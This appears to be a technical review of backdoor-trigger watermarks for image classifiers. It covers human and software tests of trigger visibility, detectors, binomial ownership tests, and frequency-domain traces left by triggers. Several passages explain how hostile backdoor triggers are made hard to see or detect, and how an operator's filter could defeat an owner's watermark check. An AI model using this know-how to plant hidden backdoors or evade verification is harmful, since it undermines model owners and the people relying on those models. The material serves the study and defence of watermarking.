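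Images with similar scores can also look distorted to different degrees. Iqbal (2026), in *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking*, found similar LPIPS values for a plainly distorted face and an object that looked much less distorted, and advises against using LPIPS alone. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) applied a range of edits to images and could not rank the edits consistently by damage, because PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS each measure a different aspect of similarity.

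*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) explains that the usual scores summarise an average difference, while watermarks often leave regular patterns that viewers notice in flat areas or when they switch between the original and the marked image. Newer scores model this more directly. One of them, FLIP, estimates what a person would see when flipping between the two images. This suits a photographer checking a marked copy, but an operator doesn't have the original to compare with a trigger, so FLIP probably overstates how easily the operator would spot it.

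### Asking people

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by showing images to people and counting their mistakes. Most of the tests relevant to triggers come from work on hostile backdoors, which use the same kinds of altered images.

*WaNet* (2021) measured visibility with a human test that several later papers follow. The researchers took 25 photographs of traffic signs, made an altered copy of each and mixed the 50 images together. They explained to 40 people how the alteration worked, then asked them whether each image was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers for each method. Guessing would be wrong half the time. For WaNet's own method, which bends the image slightly, people were wrong 28% of the time overall and 38.6% of the time on the altered images. The best older method had an error rate about a quarter as high.

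*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) repeated the test on WaNet's method, four older methods and its own, which reduces the number of colours in the image.

| Alteration | Altered images taken for genuine | Genuine images taken for altered |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Second picture blended in | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| Stripes across the image (SIG) | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Artificial reflection (ReFool) | 5.2% | 14.5% |
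| Slight bending (WaNet) | 42.0% | 21.8% |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 50.7% | 48.1% |

Patches and blended pictures are the closest to logo triggers, and people recognised more than 95% of them. People did no better than chance at recognising images with reduced colours. The colour-reduction method rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels before a smoothing step, and the rounding alone would give a PSNR of about 41 dB. The results for warped images are close to those in *WaNet*, which is reassuring because a different group of researchers ran the test.

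A trigger can be useful without being perfectly invisible. In the procedure of Poursiami and colleagues, an owner needs 14 matches out of 50. If the operator's staff recognised 96% of the triggers, the rate for patches, about two would go unnoticed and the test would fail. If they recognised 58%, the rate for bent images, about 21 would go unnoticed and the owner could still prove the case.

The staff would also mistake some customers' images for triggers. If 50 patched triggers arrived among 100,000 queries, and the staff took 5.9% of ordinary images for altered ones, they would flag about 5,900 ordinary queries along with 48 triggers. But the viewers in the experiment knew to expect many altered images. People who expected very few would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more triggers.

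Other tests ask viewers to pick the altered image from a group. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people saw groups of five images, one of them altered, with 200 groups for each dataset. The researchers had told them what such alterations usually look like, but the participants did no better than guessing, which would produce an 80% error rate. That is equivalent to a 50% error rate in WaNet's test, so comparing error rates from different designs requires knowing the chance level for each.

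*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) used a similar test to check alterations that the researchers had assessed with SSIM. The data came from cameras that record changes in brightness over time. Twenty-five people each looked for one altered image among four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On average, 50.6% found a fixed mark, 73.3% a moving one, and 84% a mark whose position the researchers had chosen to suit the data. A fourth type of alteration spreads over the whole image; 96% found the stronger version and 4% (one person) found the weaker. That 4% is well below what guessing would give, so something about one of the clean images may have drawn people's choices. With so few viewers, it is safer to conclude only that the weak version was hard to find.

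Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with more than 30,000 judgements from over 1,500 completed questionnaires. They asked people whether they could see a difference between an original and an altered image, and whether they could identify an altered image without seeing the original. Most of the 20 attacks made visible changes, although their designers had generally described them as stealthy or expected them to be. Some of the 24 image scores they tried were a useful guide, but a significant gap remained between the scores and what people noticed.

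A large change can also pass unnoticed if it looks natural. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023), the trigger was a harness that software had added to the scene. Forty people tried to tell ten such images from ten photographs that had contained a harness from the start. They were wrong 51.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The harness was visible, and adding an object changes many pixels by a large amount, so the edited images would have a poor PSNR score even though people could not pick them out.

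Google DeepMind has applied its image watermark to more than ten billion images and video frames, and it relies on human judgement to test whether the watermark is visible. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call the common automatic scores unreliable and use them only as stand-ins during development. Their raters look for visible flaws in both marked and unmarked images, because people also find flaws in unaltered pictures. The watermark counts as invisible if the rates of reported flaws in the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. The raters do not need the original image, so this test suits triggers well.

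### What a sound report of visibility contains

A paper that describes its triggers as hard to see should give enough information for a reader to judge that claim:

- The size of the images, the number of triggers and the range of pixel values. Without these, a reader cannot convert a PSNR into a typical change or compare it with another paper's.
- PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS together, with the spread across the trigger set and the scores of the worst triggers as well as the average.
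- Sample triggers, including some with smooth backgrounds, and enlarged pictures of the differences. These would expose a small mark that the averages hide.
- A test in which people look for triggers among ordinary images from the same service, without seeing the originals. The paper should state how many people took part, what they knew beforehand and how often they would be right by guessing.
- Separate error rates for triggers and ordinary images, since viewers who call everything a trigger will catch every one.
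- An obvious trigger, such as a logo, in the same test. If people miss that too, they were not paying attention, and their failure to find the fainter triggers means little.
- A round in which people see many triggers from one set together, since a repeated mark is easier to spot.

For abstract art and other unrelated images, the paper should omit the three similarity scores and report only the viewing test. For unaltered photographs, it should also report whether the viewers saw the model's answers, since only the wrong label could reveal those triggers.

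## How reliably can software pick out visible triggers?

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a trigger with the original image, which the operator of a copied model does not have. Researchers can better approximate the operator's situation by running a detector on a mix of triggers and ordinary images and counting its mistakes. The detector's accuracy depends heavily on whether it was trained on examples of triggers or only on ordinary images.

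### Detectors trained on examples of triggers

In 2019, Li, Hu and colleagues tested the kind of detector they had described for Eve. They assumed that Eve has a tenth of the original training images and knows how the owner makes triggers, so she can make an equal number of triggers herself. They trained a small classifier to tell the images from the triggers, and tried it on the older kinds of trigger, including added words, added noise, unrelated images, abstract art and the message mark.

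The classifier separated all of these from ordinary images with an AUC above 0.94, so given a random trigger and a random ordinary image, it rates the trigger as more suspicious over 94% of the time. Eve also has the stolen network, which has already learned to extract useful features from images. When the researchers built the classifier on features from a trained network, the AUC for the older triggers rose to 0.98. The AUC for their own hidden-logo triggers was much closer to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing.

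Li, Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, turned this kind of test into a score for comparing watermarks. A "capsulation attack" is their name for putting a filter in front of a stolen model. The score is

CAScore = 2 × (1 − best AUC)

where "best" means the highest AUC that any detector achieves. If the best detector can only guess, its AUC is 0.5 and the CAScore is 1. If some detector separates the two groups perfectly, the CAScore is 0.

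Nobody can try every possible detector, so a published CAScore is an upper limit. A better detector could later lower any score above zero.

Li, Wang and Zhu tried four common types of classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10, giving them up to 500 triggers and 500 ordinary images as examples. Noise triggers had a CAScore of 0.00, as did stamps, a category that includes logos. For the score to round to 0.00, the best AUC must have been above 0.997. Triggers with pixel values outside the normal range scored 0.08, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96. The 2019 AUCs of 0.94 and 0.98 would give CAScores of 0.12 and 0.04.

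*Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, a later version of the work by Li, Wang and Zhu, added a third collection of photographs and reached the same conclusions. It also tested the filter in front of networks that each had 100 triggers. Watermarks with low scores lost their preset answers, and the operator lost little.

In both groups' tests, the training examples and the test triggers came from the same generator. The results therefore apply to an adversary who can closely reproduce the owner's kind of trigger. The tests didn't measure how well a detector trained on one word would recognise another.

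In recent tests, conspicuous triggers in other media have been no harder for software to detect. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) reports that a detector caught more than 98% of verification texts containing many trigger words. In *Cert-LAS* (2026), one watermark for image generators scored above 95% on a test for out-of-place words in the prompt.

### Detectors fitted only to ordinary images

An operator who doesn't know what the triggers look like cannot collect examples of them. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that needs no such examples. For each class, they trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on ordinary images. The detector classified a query as a trigger if the reconstruction differed too much from the original.

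They set the limits so that the detector would flag at most 0.1% of the images used for fitting. They then tested it on equal numbers of triggers and other ordinary images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for the five visible triggers.

| Trigger | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
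| Added word ("content") | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 79.6 | 89.2 |
| Added noise | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Message mark | 98.3 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| Unrelated image | 98.3 | 97.9 | 49.7 | 39.4 | 86.7 |
| Abstract art | 99.5 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 |

Each figure is the average of the share of triggers the detector caught and the share of ordinary images it let through. On CIFAR-10, the detector must therefore have caught at least 97% of the word triggers, 99% of the noise triggers and 88% of the message marks, even if it never flagged an ordinary image.

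Abstract images were much harder to detect. If false alarms on CIFAR-10 were as rare as the noise result implies, the detector caught only about 35 of every 100. It caught almost none of the unrelated images.

The detector measures how well an autoencoder can redraw a picture, which has little to do with the subject that makes an abstract painting stand out to a person. Autoencoders usually keep broad shapes and colours and lose fine, unpredictable detail. If an owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, even an autoencoder that recovered the original photograph perfectly would show a mean squared error of about 400, because it could not predict the speckles. A printed word may also be hard to redraw, because it has sharp edges where the ordinary images have none. A painting with large, smooth areas has little detail to lose, so the autoencoder may redraw it more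 accurately than a photograph of a shaggy dog.

This explanation also fits the results on MNIST. The ordinary images are all handwritten digits, so the autoencoders learned to redraw very little else, and abstract art can be detected almost perfectly. CIFAR-10 photographs are far more varied, so an autoencoder trained on them can probably redraw many pictures from outside the dataset.

An operator who knows only what ordinary images look like may therefore miss abstract art used as a trigger, but one who knows the method will probably spot it, since the classifiers of Li, Hu and colleagues recognised it along with the other older triggers.

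### Detectors that miss a readable word

Yang and colleagues report a very different result in the appendix to *ComMark*, using two general-purpose methods for finding unusual data. Local outlier factor compares how closely packed the data are around a point with how closely packed they are around its neighbours. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Each cell gives the percentage of images flagged by local outlier factor, then by isolation forest.

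| Images | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (false alarms) | 14.7 / 13.5 | 10.2 / 13.4 | 7.6 / 12.3 | 18.8 / 20.7 |
| Added word ("TEST") | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 12.1 | 7.2 / 11.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Added noise | 0 / 0 | 10.3 / 13.3 | 7.5 / 12.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Abstract art | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Two photographs joined | 29.2 / 10.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46.0 / 36.0 |

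On CIFAR-10, local outlier factor flagged 10.0% of the pictures with "TEST" across them and 10.2% of the ordinary ones, so it did no better than flagging one query in ten at random. Noise was no easier to detect, and neither method flagged any abstract art on any dataset. Of the four kinds of trigger in the table, the joined photographs were the only ones that either method flagged noticeably more often than ordinary images, and only on two of the four datasets.

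Lee and colleagues' detector caught nearly all word and noise triggers on CIFAR-10, so the difference in results most likely comes from the detectors rather than the triggers. General outlier methods look for points that are unusual by one particular measure, and a readable word is not necessarily unusual by that measure.

The zero detection rates are not evidence of good concealment either. If a set of 100 triggers were indistinguishable from ordinary traffic signs, local outlier factor would flag about 15 of them, and the chance of it flagging none would be roughly one in eight million. So the triggers did differ from ordinary images, but in a way that the method treats as typical. One possible reason is that similar triggers form a dense cluster, in which each point looks normal for its surroundings. The results for unaltered photographs used as triggers were closer to what one would expect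 if there were nothing to detect. Local outlier factor flagged 9.8% of them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where its false alarm rates were 10.2% and 7.6% respectively.

A detector's failure to find a faint trigger means little unless it catches a known visible trigger in the same test. Yang and colleagues treat a 0% detection rate for their compressed photographs as evidence that these are well hidden, but the same detectors also gave 0% for abstract art, which people would easily spot. A readable word is a good visible trigger to include because better detectors find it easily.

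### What recognition does to an ownership claim

Detection results are easier to judge once we know how many triggers an owner can afford to lose. Suppose Alice sends 100 triggers to Eve's service, which sorts images into ten classes. The stolen model returns the preset label for 99% of the triggers that reach it. Eve's filter recognises a share d of the triggers and answers those with a random label, which matches the preset one a tenth of the time. On average, Alice will count

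99 × (1 − d) + 10 × d = 99 − 89d

matches. If the filter recognises 60% of the triggers, about 46 matches remain. If it recognises 97%, about 13 remain, against 10 by chance.

To decide whether 46 or 13 is enough, Alice can use a binomial test. It asks how often a model with no watermark would reach the same count by luck. If each of n triggers independently has a chance p of matching, the probability of at least k matches is

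P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n. With n = 100 and p = 0.1, an unmarked model reaches 20 matches about twice in a thousand tries and 21 matches about 0.8 times in a thousand. An owner who wants to keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand therefore needs 21.

| Triggers recognised | Average matches left | Chance that an unmarked model gets as many | Meets a 90-match threshold? | Meets a 21-match threshold? |
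|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | below 10⁻⁹⁰ | yes | yes |
| 20% | 81 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | no | yes |
| 60% | 46 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | no | yes |
| 88% | 21 | about 0.0008 | no | borderline |
| 97% | 13 | about 0.20 | no | no |
| 100% | 10 | about 0.55 | no | no |

Forty-six matches would be overwhelming evidence of a watermark, even though the model missed more than half of the preset answers. Thirteen would be almost no evidence, because about one in five unmarked models matches at least that many. If software recognised 97% of the triggers, Alice would reach 21 matches only about once in a hundred attempts.

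The number of triggers Eve must recognise to defeat the claim depends heavily on the threshold. Li, Hu and colleagues describe a threshold "close to 1", meaning that nearly all the triggers must match. Eve needs to recognise only about 11 triggers if Alice requires 90 matches, but about 88 if Alice requires 21. A threshold near 100% makes sense when nobody interferes with the queries, but it loses most of the protection that a large trigger set offers.

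Papers use different minimum success rates. Lee and colleagues call it challenging to set one and report results for minimums from 10% to 80%. The number of classes also affects how easily an unmarked model can reach a given rate. With ten classes, more than half of all unmarked models would reach 10 matches out of 100, while fewer than one in a million would with 100 classes and random labels.

Lee and colleagues count a watermark as vulnerable to detection when the detector makes at least 85% of its decisions correctly. They tested 55 marked networks across eleven watermarking methods, and 38 were vulnerable by this rule. But a detector can reach 85% by catching only 70% of the triggers and raising no false alarms. That would leave Alice with about 37 matches, more than enough for a statistical test. Some of the 38 watermarks could therefore still have served as evidence, though word and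 noise triggers on CIFAR-10 would not. The message mark is borderline, because the lowest detection rate consistent with its result, 88%, would leave about 21 matches.

A larger trigger set can make up for some of the triggers lost to a filter. Li, Wang and Zhu prove that if the threshold is a fixed share of the triggers, set above the chance rate, the probability of reaching it by luck falls exponentially as the number of triggers grows. With about 1,200 triggers instead of 100, an owner would have a roughly even chance of passing the test even if a filter recognised 97% of them. Sending that many queries could attract attention, especially if all the images carry the same word.

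Eve might instead answer recognised triggers with any label except the one the model chose, as in the attack that Li, Wang and Zhu describe. The model nearly always chooses the preset label, so the recognised triggers would almost never match. If the filter recognised 97% of the triggers, Alice would count about 3 matches, and an unmarked model gets 3 or fewer less than 1% of the time. If the filter recognised every trigger, she would probably count zero, which an unmarked model gets about once in 38,000 tries. An owner who allowed for this in advance could take a count far below 10 as a sign of a filter.

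### How often unmarked models match

All these figures assume that an unmarked model matches each trigger one time in ten, but having ten classes doesn't guarantee that rate. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, fed 10 million random images to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network put 99.6% of them in a single class and never used five of the ten classes. A network trained on CIFAR-100 put 94% of the images in one class and none in 49 others.

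Suppose an owner uses random images as triggers and gives them all the same preset label. If a model not copied from the owner's assigns most random images to that class, it would match the label on almost every trigger. If it rarely uses that class for random images, it would match on almost none. The binomial test with p = 0.1 would be wrong in both cases. The test also assumes that the triggers are independent, which they are not, because the model would match on nearly all of them or nearly none.

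Poursiami and colleagues solve this problem by drawing each trigger's label at random from all the classes, without regard to the image or any model's output. With ten classes, a model unrelated to the watermark then has exactly a one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger's label, even if it outputs the same class for every query.

Choi and colleagues calculate that an owner needs only 14 matches out of 100 to keep the chance of a false ownership claim succeeding by luck below one in ten million. The binomial test would put that chance at about 12%. Their threshold is so low because a network that puts nearly all random images in one class will match nearly every trigger with that label and almost no others, so the count hardly varies. Their calculation assumes that the labels are spread evenly, with ten triggers in that class. If the labels are random, 14 or more triggers will have that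 label about 12% of the time, and an innocent model would then reach the threshold. An owner can guard against this by checking how many triggers have that label before relying on 14, or by using the more cautious threshold of 21.

When labels are not random, the owner must measure the chance rate on models without the watermark. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with small pictures of clothing in ten classes. An unmarked network gave the preset answer to 7.7% of the word triggers, 8.9% of the noise triggers, 12.6% of the abstract images and 1.1% of the unrelated images.

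These differences change the number of matches an owner needs. If each of 100 triggers independently has a 1.1% chance of matching, requiring 6 matches keeps the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand. At 12.6%, the owner needs 25 matches to stay below the same risk. Assuming 10% for both would make the test too strict for the unrelated images and too lenient for the abstract ones.

Testing on one unmarked model is not enough, because networks trained in different ways make different mistakes. In *DeepTracer*, the owner makes triggers by combining four photographs and claims ownership if the success rate is above 20%. Yang and colleagues checked that threshold on networks trained on similar photographs, networks trained with various methods of altering or mixing images, and networks that carried other watermarks. The highest success rate was 7.6%, from a network with a watermark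 of the same kind but different source classes and a different label, so the threshold produced no false accusations in these tests.

### What false alarms cost the operator

Eve could catch every trigger by flagging every query, but her service would then be useless. If her filter gives random answers to a share f of ordinary images (the false alarm rate), the service's accuracy falls by about f × (a − 1/C), where a is the accuracy without the filter and C is the number of classes. For a model with ten classes and 93% accuracy, a false alarm rate of 1% lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

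The outlier detectors in *ComMark* would lower accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, local outlier factor had a false alarm rate of 10.2%, and Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 8.1 to 8.5 points, close to what the formula gives. An operator using it would still miss about nine in ten of the pictures marked "TEST".

False alarms can also be much more common than the operator planned. Lee and colleagues limited them to 0.1% on the images used to fit their detector. Yet on TinyImageNet, the detector was right only 39.4% of the time when it had to pick out unrelated images. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 50%. The lower score means it flagged ordinary images more often than triggers, by at least 21 percentage points, so its false alarm rate on new images was at least 21%. The researchers attribute the weak results on that dataset to having as few as 25 images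 per class to fit the detector. A service whose customers send captioned, grainy or otherwise odd photographs could have similar trouble.

AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator must accept to catch a given share of the triggers. We can estimate this by assuming that the detector's scores for triggers and for ordinary images follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may be distributed differently, so the figures below are only a rough guide.

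| AUC | Triggers caught at 1% false alarms | Average matches left | False alarm rate needed to bring matches down to 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 45% | 59 | 15% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 35 | 4% |
| 0.9975 | 95% | 14 | 0.2% |

A filter with an AUC of 0.94 would have to spoil the answers to about 15% of customers' images to defeat a 21-match threshold, but fewer than three in 10,000 to defeat a 90-match threshold. An owner who uses a statistical test, and so the lower threshold, therefore forces the operator either to find a much better detector or to accept far more false alarms.

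The operator can find a better detector for word and noise triggers. Li, Wang and Zhu measured a CAScore of 0.00 for both, which, allowing for rounding, means an AUC of at least 0.9975. At an AUC of 0.9975, the operator could spoil the claim by giving random answers to about two customers in a thousand.

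## Does an invisible trigger escape software too?

Software trained on examples recognises triggers made of words or noise almost perfectly, so some owners use triggers with no obvious mark. One design hides a logo inside a photograph, and another removes some of the photograph's finest detail. People have trouble seeing either change, but software may still detect it.

### Training a network to hide a logo

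In 2019, Li, Hu and colleagues built what they call a blind watermark, meaning one that people can't perceive. It uses three networks that train together:

- The encoder takes a photograph and the owner's logo and produces a new image of the same size, which becomes the trigger. It mixes the two inputs early on, so traces of the logo spread across the whole picture.
- The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it is an original photograph.
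- The host network is the classifier that the owner wants to protect.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers used 500 training photographs as sources and randomly assigned each a preset label. In every round they updated the discriminator, then the encoder, then the host network, which received 20 triggers along with 100 ordinary photographs.

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a single number, its loss. For a photograph x, the trigger x′ made from it and the preset label t, the loss is

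α(x − x′)² + β(1 − SSIM(x, x′)) − γ log D(x′) − δ log H(x′, t)

averaged over a batch of photographs. The four terms are:

- **Pixel error (α = 3).** This term grows as the trigger's pixel values move away from the original's.
- **Structure (β = 5).** Pixel error ignores patterns in the image, so the researchers added SSIM, which compares them.
- **Discriminator (γ = 0.1).** D(x′) is the discriminator's probability that the trigger is an original. The term shrinks as the discriminator accepts more triggers as genuine.
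- **Preset label (δ = 0.01).** H(x′, t) is the probability that the host network gives to the preset label. This term favours changes that the host network can learn easily.

The researchers chose the weights by trying many combinations. The weights don't rank the terms by importance, because the terms differ in size. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the PSNR and SSIM that Yang and colleagues measured for hidden-logo triggers on CIFAR-10, the weighted pixel error is about 0.0006 and the structure term about 0.02. The discriminator term is 0.07 when the discriminator can only guess. The label term is about 0.02 when the host network gives the preset label a 10% probability, and 0.001 at 90%.

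The first three terms keep the trigger close to ordinary photographs, while the fourth favours a difference that the host network can use, so the trigger isn't meant to be a perfect copy. Li, Hu and colleagues write that a smaller difference protects better against detection but makes the watermark less effective.

In tests of the method on 15 networks, the marked networks returned the preset label for more than 90% of triggers, and the unmarked ones did so for 9% to 13%, about what guessing would give.

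The hidden logo is also much harder to copy than a printed one. When the researchers magnified the differences between triggers and originals fivefold, each image had its own pattern of distortion, which followed the texture of the photograph. They also trained the encoder and host network five times from different random starting points. Triggers from one run mostly failed on the networks from the others, although one combination reached 68%. This protects against forgery, but one detector might still work on triggers from every encoder, because encoders from different runs could leave similar statistical traces.

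### The detection record of the hidden logo

In the first tests, hidden logos were hard to detect. The simple classifier that Li, Hu and colleagues used on the older triggers reached an AUC of 0.5 on them, which is no better than chance. Using features from a trained image network raised the AUC to 0.65.

If no detector could do better than an AUC of 0.65, the triggers would be very safe. By the bell-curve estimate used for visible triggers, a filter with that AUC would catch about 4% of triggers at a 1% false alarm rate, and Alice would still count about 95 matches out of 100. To reduce that count to 21, Eve would have to give random answers to more than 70% of ordinary queries.

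But the simple classifier was a weak test, because the encoder had already trained against a discriminator with the same kind of structure. The classifier consisted of a few fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. A different kind of network achieved a higher AUC.

Lee and colleagues got a much less favourable result in 2021 with their autoencoder test, which used no examples of triggers. It made the right decision for 94.8% of images on MNIST, 85.6% on traffic signs, 89.4% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 79.4% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the test detected the hidden logo more easily than abstract art (67.5%), although a person would find the abstract art far more easily.

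Lee and colleagues call the 2019 test naive, and their own result supports this, since their detector did better with less information about the triggers. But their detector also used the class that the copied model predicted for each query, and redrew the image with the autoencoder for that class. If a trigger made from a picture of a cat had the preset label "truck", the detector used an autoencoder trained only on trucks, which might redraw a cat badly even if the image contained no hidden logo.

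Lee and colleagues ran the same test on unaltered photographs with false labels, which lets us estimate how much the wrong label contributed. On traffic signs, the detector was right 85.5% of the time, almost the same as for the hidden logo, so the logo may not have helped the detector there. On CIFAR-10, it was right 78.0% of the time, 11 points lower than for the hidden logo. If the false alarm rates were the same, the detector caught about 23 more triggers in every 100 because of the alteration. The gap was widest on MNIST, with 62.5% for unaltered images and 94.8% for the hidden logo. Handwritten digits have plain backgrounds, where even a small change may be easy for a program to detect.

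Detection at this level also would not always defeat an ownership claim. The CIFAR-10 result implies that the detector caught about 79% of the triggers, if false alarms were as rare as its results for noise suggest. An owner with 100 triggers would then count about 29 matches on average. An unmarked model would match that many by luck about once in ten million tries. The owner would fail a test that required 90 matches but would usually pass one that required 21.

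How well the watermark is hidden also varies from one trained encoder to another, as the hidden logo's poor similarity scores on CIFAR-100 suggested. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Image Watermarking Efficiently Protect Deep-Learning-Based Image Classifiers?*, applied the original method to images of 256 by 256 pixels, which have 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph. They found that the watermark was clearly visible, which made it easy to evade. They made it less visible by replacing the discriminator with a program that extracts the hidden watermark and by changing the training procedure, but concluded that the method needed further security improvements before practical use.

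Given these results, the AUC of 0.5 is a poor guide to what an owner should expect. It comes from one set of encoders, trained on very small images and tested against a detector much like the one used in training.

### A faint trigger that simple classifiers recognise

Li, Wang and Zhu tested a different invisible trigger, which they call steganographic because it conceals a slight change in the image. It comes from earlier work by two of them on watermarks that can pass through an autoencoder. The simple classifiers that recognised noise and stamps also recognised this trigger.

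Its CAScore was at most 0.06, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. This CAScore is slightly lower than the one for triggers with pixel values outside the normal range, so the invisible change was, if anything, easier to detect. A design that gets past one kind of program can therefore be easily detected by another.

A filter with an AUC of 0.97 would help Eve much more than one with an AUC of 0.65. By the same bell-curve estimate, it would catch about 63% of the triggers at a 1% false alarm rate, leaving about 43 matches. To reduce the matches to 21, she would have to spoil the answers to about 7% of ordinary queries, which is substantial but far below the 70% or more needed at an AUC of 0.65.

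### Why an unseen change can still be regular

A program can detect a change that a person would miss against the rest of the picture, because it can add up small pieces of evidence from every pixel.

Suppose an owner raises or lowers each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by two levels, always in the same secret pattern. The PSNR is 42 dB, and few people would see any difference. If the values in ordinary photographs have a standard deviation of 20 levels, each change is only a tenth of a standard deviation.

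A program that knows the pattern can add the values the owner raised and subtract those the owner lowered. The owner's changes then add up to 2 × 3,072, or 6,144 levels. If the ordinary variation is independent from one value to the next, it partly cancels out, leaving a standard deviation of about 20 × √3,072, or 1,109 levels. The trigger's total is therefore about 5.5 standard deviations from that of an ordinary photograph. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not independent, so the figure would differ, but the principle is the same.

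The hidden logo avoids this weakness because its distortion differs from image to image. But changes that differ in their exact pixels can still share a property, such as how much fine detail they add.

Researchers can measure fine detail with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves represent gradual changes, such as the shading of a sky, while high-frequency waves represent sharp edges and fine texture. The strengths of these waves form the image's frequency spectrum.

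Most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies, because colours usually change gradually from one pixel to the next. On average, energy falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the frequency. A faint change that would be negligible at low frequencies can therefore be large relative to the photograph's own energy at high frequencies.

Random noise with a standard deviation of two levels adds a variance of 4 to every wave. Suppose a slow wave has a variance of 90,000 in ordinary photographs and a very fast one has a variance of 1. The noise raises the first to 90,004, a negligible change, but raises the second to 5, so the finest detail has five times its usual energy even though the picture looks the same.

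### Finding triggers in the spectrum

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined the frequency spectra of images with hostile backdoor triggers. Every kind of trigger they tried left unusually strong high frequencies. Small patches add them through their sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures adds them by making neighbouring pixels less alike. Patterns computed to be too faint to see already consisted mainly of high frequencies.

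They then trained a detector on the spectra of ordinary images and of images they had altered in simple ways, such as adding random blocks, noise or shadows. The detector saw none of the actual triggers during training. For comparison, they trained another detector on the pixels. The table shows the share of triggers each detector caught on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Caught from the spectrum | Caught from the pixels |
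|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Second picture blended in | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Mark stamped over a large area | 99.99% | 72.2% |
| Faint pattern, limited in total strength | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| Hidden pattern, limited in number of pixels | 100% | 0% |

The spectrum detector missed more of the visible white squares than of either hidden pattern, so a trigger's visibility did not predict how easily the detector found it. The detector caught 98.5% on average across all triggers and datasets.

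The pixel results are less informative. The pixel detector missed nearly all the white squares, even though its training images included random white blocks. A better detector might have found much more in the same pixels, so the table shows strong evidence in the spectrum but doesn't rule out similar evidence in the pixels.

False alarms also limit how an operator could use such a detector. The reported accuracies imply a false alarm rate of 2.3% on CIFAR-10 but 12% on traffic signs, which would spoil the answers to about one customer in eight. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to traffic signs, it caught 99.95% of the faint patterns but flagged about 63% of the ordinary signs. Further training on 200 images, half of them ordinary signs, reduced the false alarm rate to about 17%.

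These were backdoor triggers, and they included neither ComMark nor the hidden logo of Li, Hu and colleagues. The hidden logo might leave a similar trace, but training its encoder against a discriminator could have reduced that trace. The high detection rates are therefore only a reason to test the hidden logo's spectrum.

### Triggers with a more natural spectrum

An owner could try to avoid adding high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues first smoothed existing patterns, but networks trained on these returned the attacker's label only 75.5% of the time on average and became less accurate on ordinary images. They then calculated a smooth pattern for the purpose. A network trained on it returned the attacker's label 97.25% of the time and classified 84.54% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 85.50% for an unaltered network.

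The calculated smooth pattern left no visible excess of high frequencies in the average spectrum. The detector did not detect it even after further training on a different smoothed pattern. But after training on examples of the calculated pattern, 82.5% of the detector's decisions about it were right. The detector also detected, on average, 89.4% of other smoothed patterns that it had not been trained on.

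Avoiding high frequencies therefore hid the trigger from a program looking for the wrong kind of change, but gave much less protection once the program had suitable examples. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) also warns that badly chosen changes to selected frequencies can leave recognisable traces in the spectrum, so its trigger is designed to be hidden in both the pixels and the spectrum.

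### Removing detail instead of adding it

Fine detail is a convenient place to hide a trigger because people are less sensitive to changes there. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) points out, however, that many invisible triggers rely on the same high frequencies that image compression tends to remove or distort. Yang and colleagues' method, ComMark, uses the removal of these frequencies as the trigger.

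The owner makes a ComMark trigger as follows:

1. The owner separates the photograph's brightness from its colour, since people are more sensitive to differences in brightness.
2. The owner divides each part into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 16 such blocks.
3. A cosine transform turns each block into 64 numbers, which give the strengths of 64 waves.
4. The owner rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for most of the finer waves. This is called quantisation.
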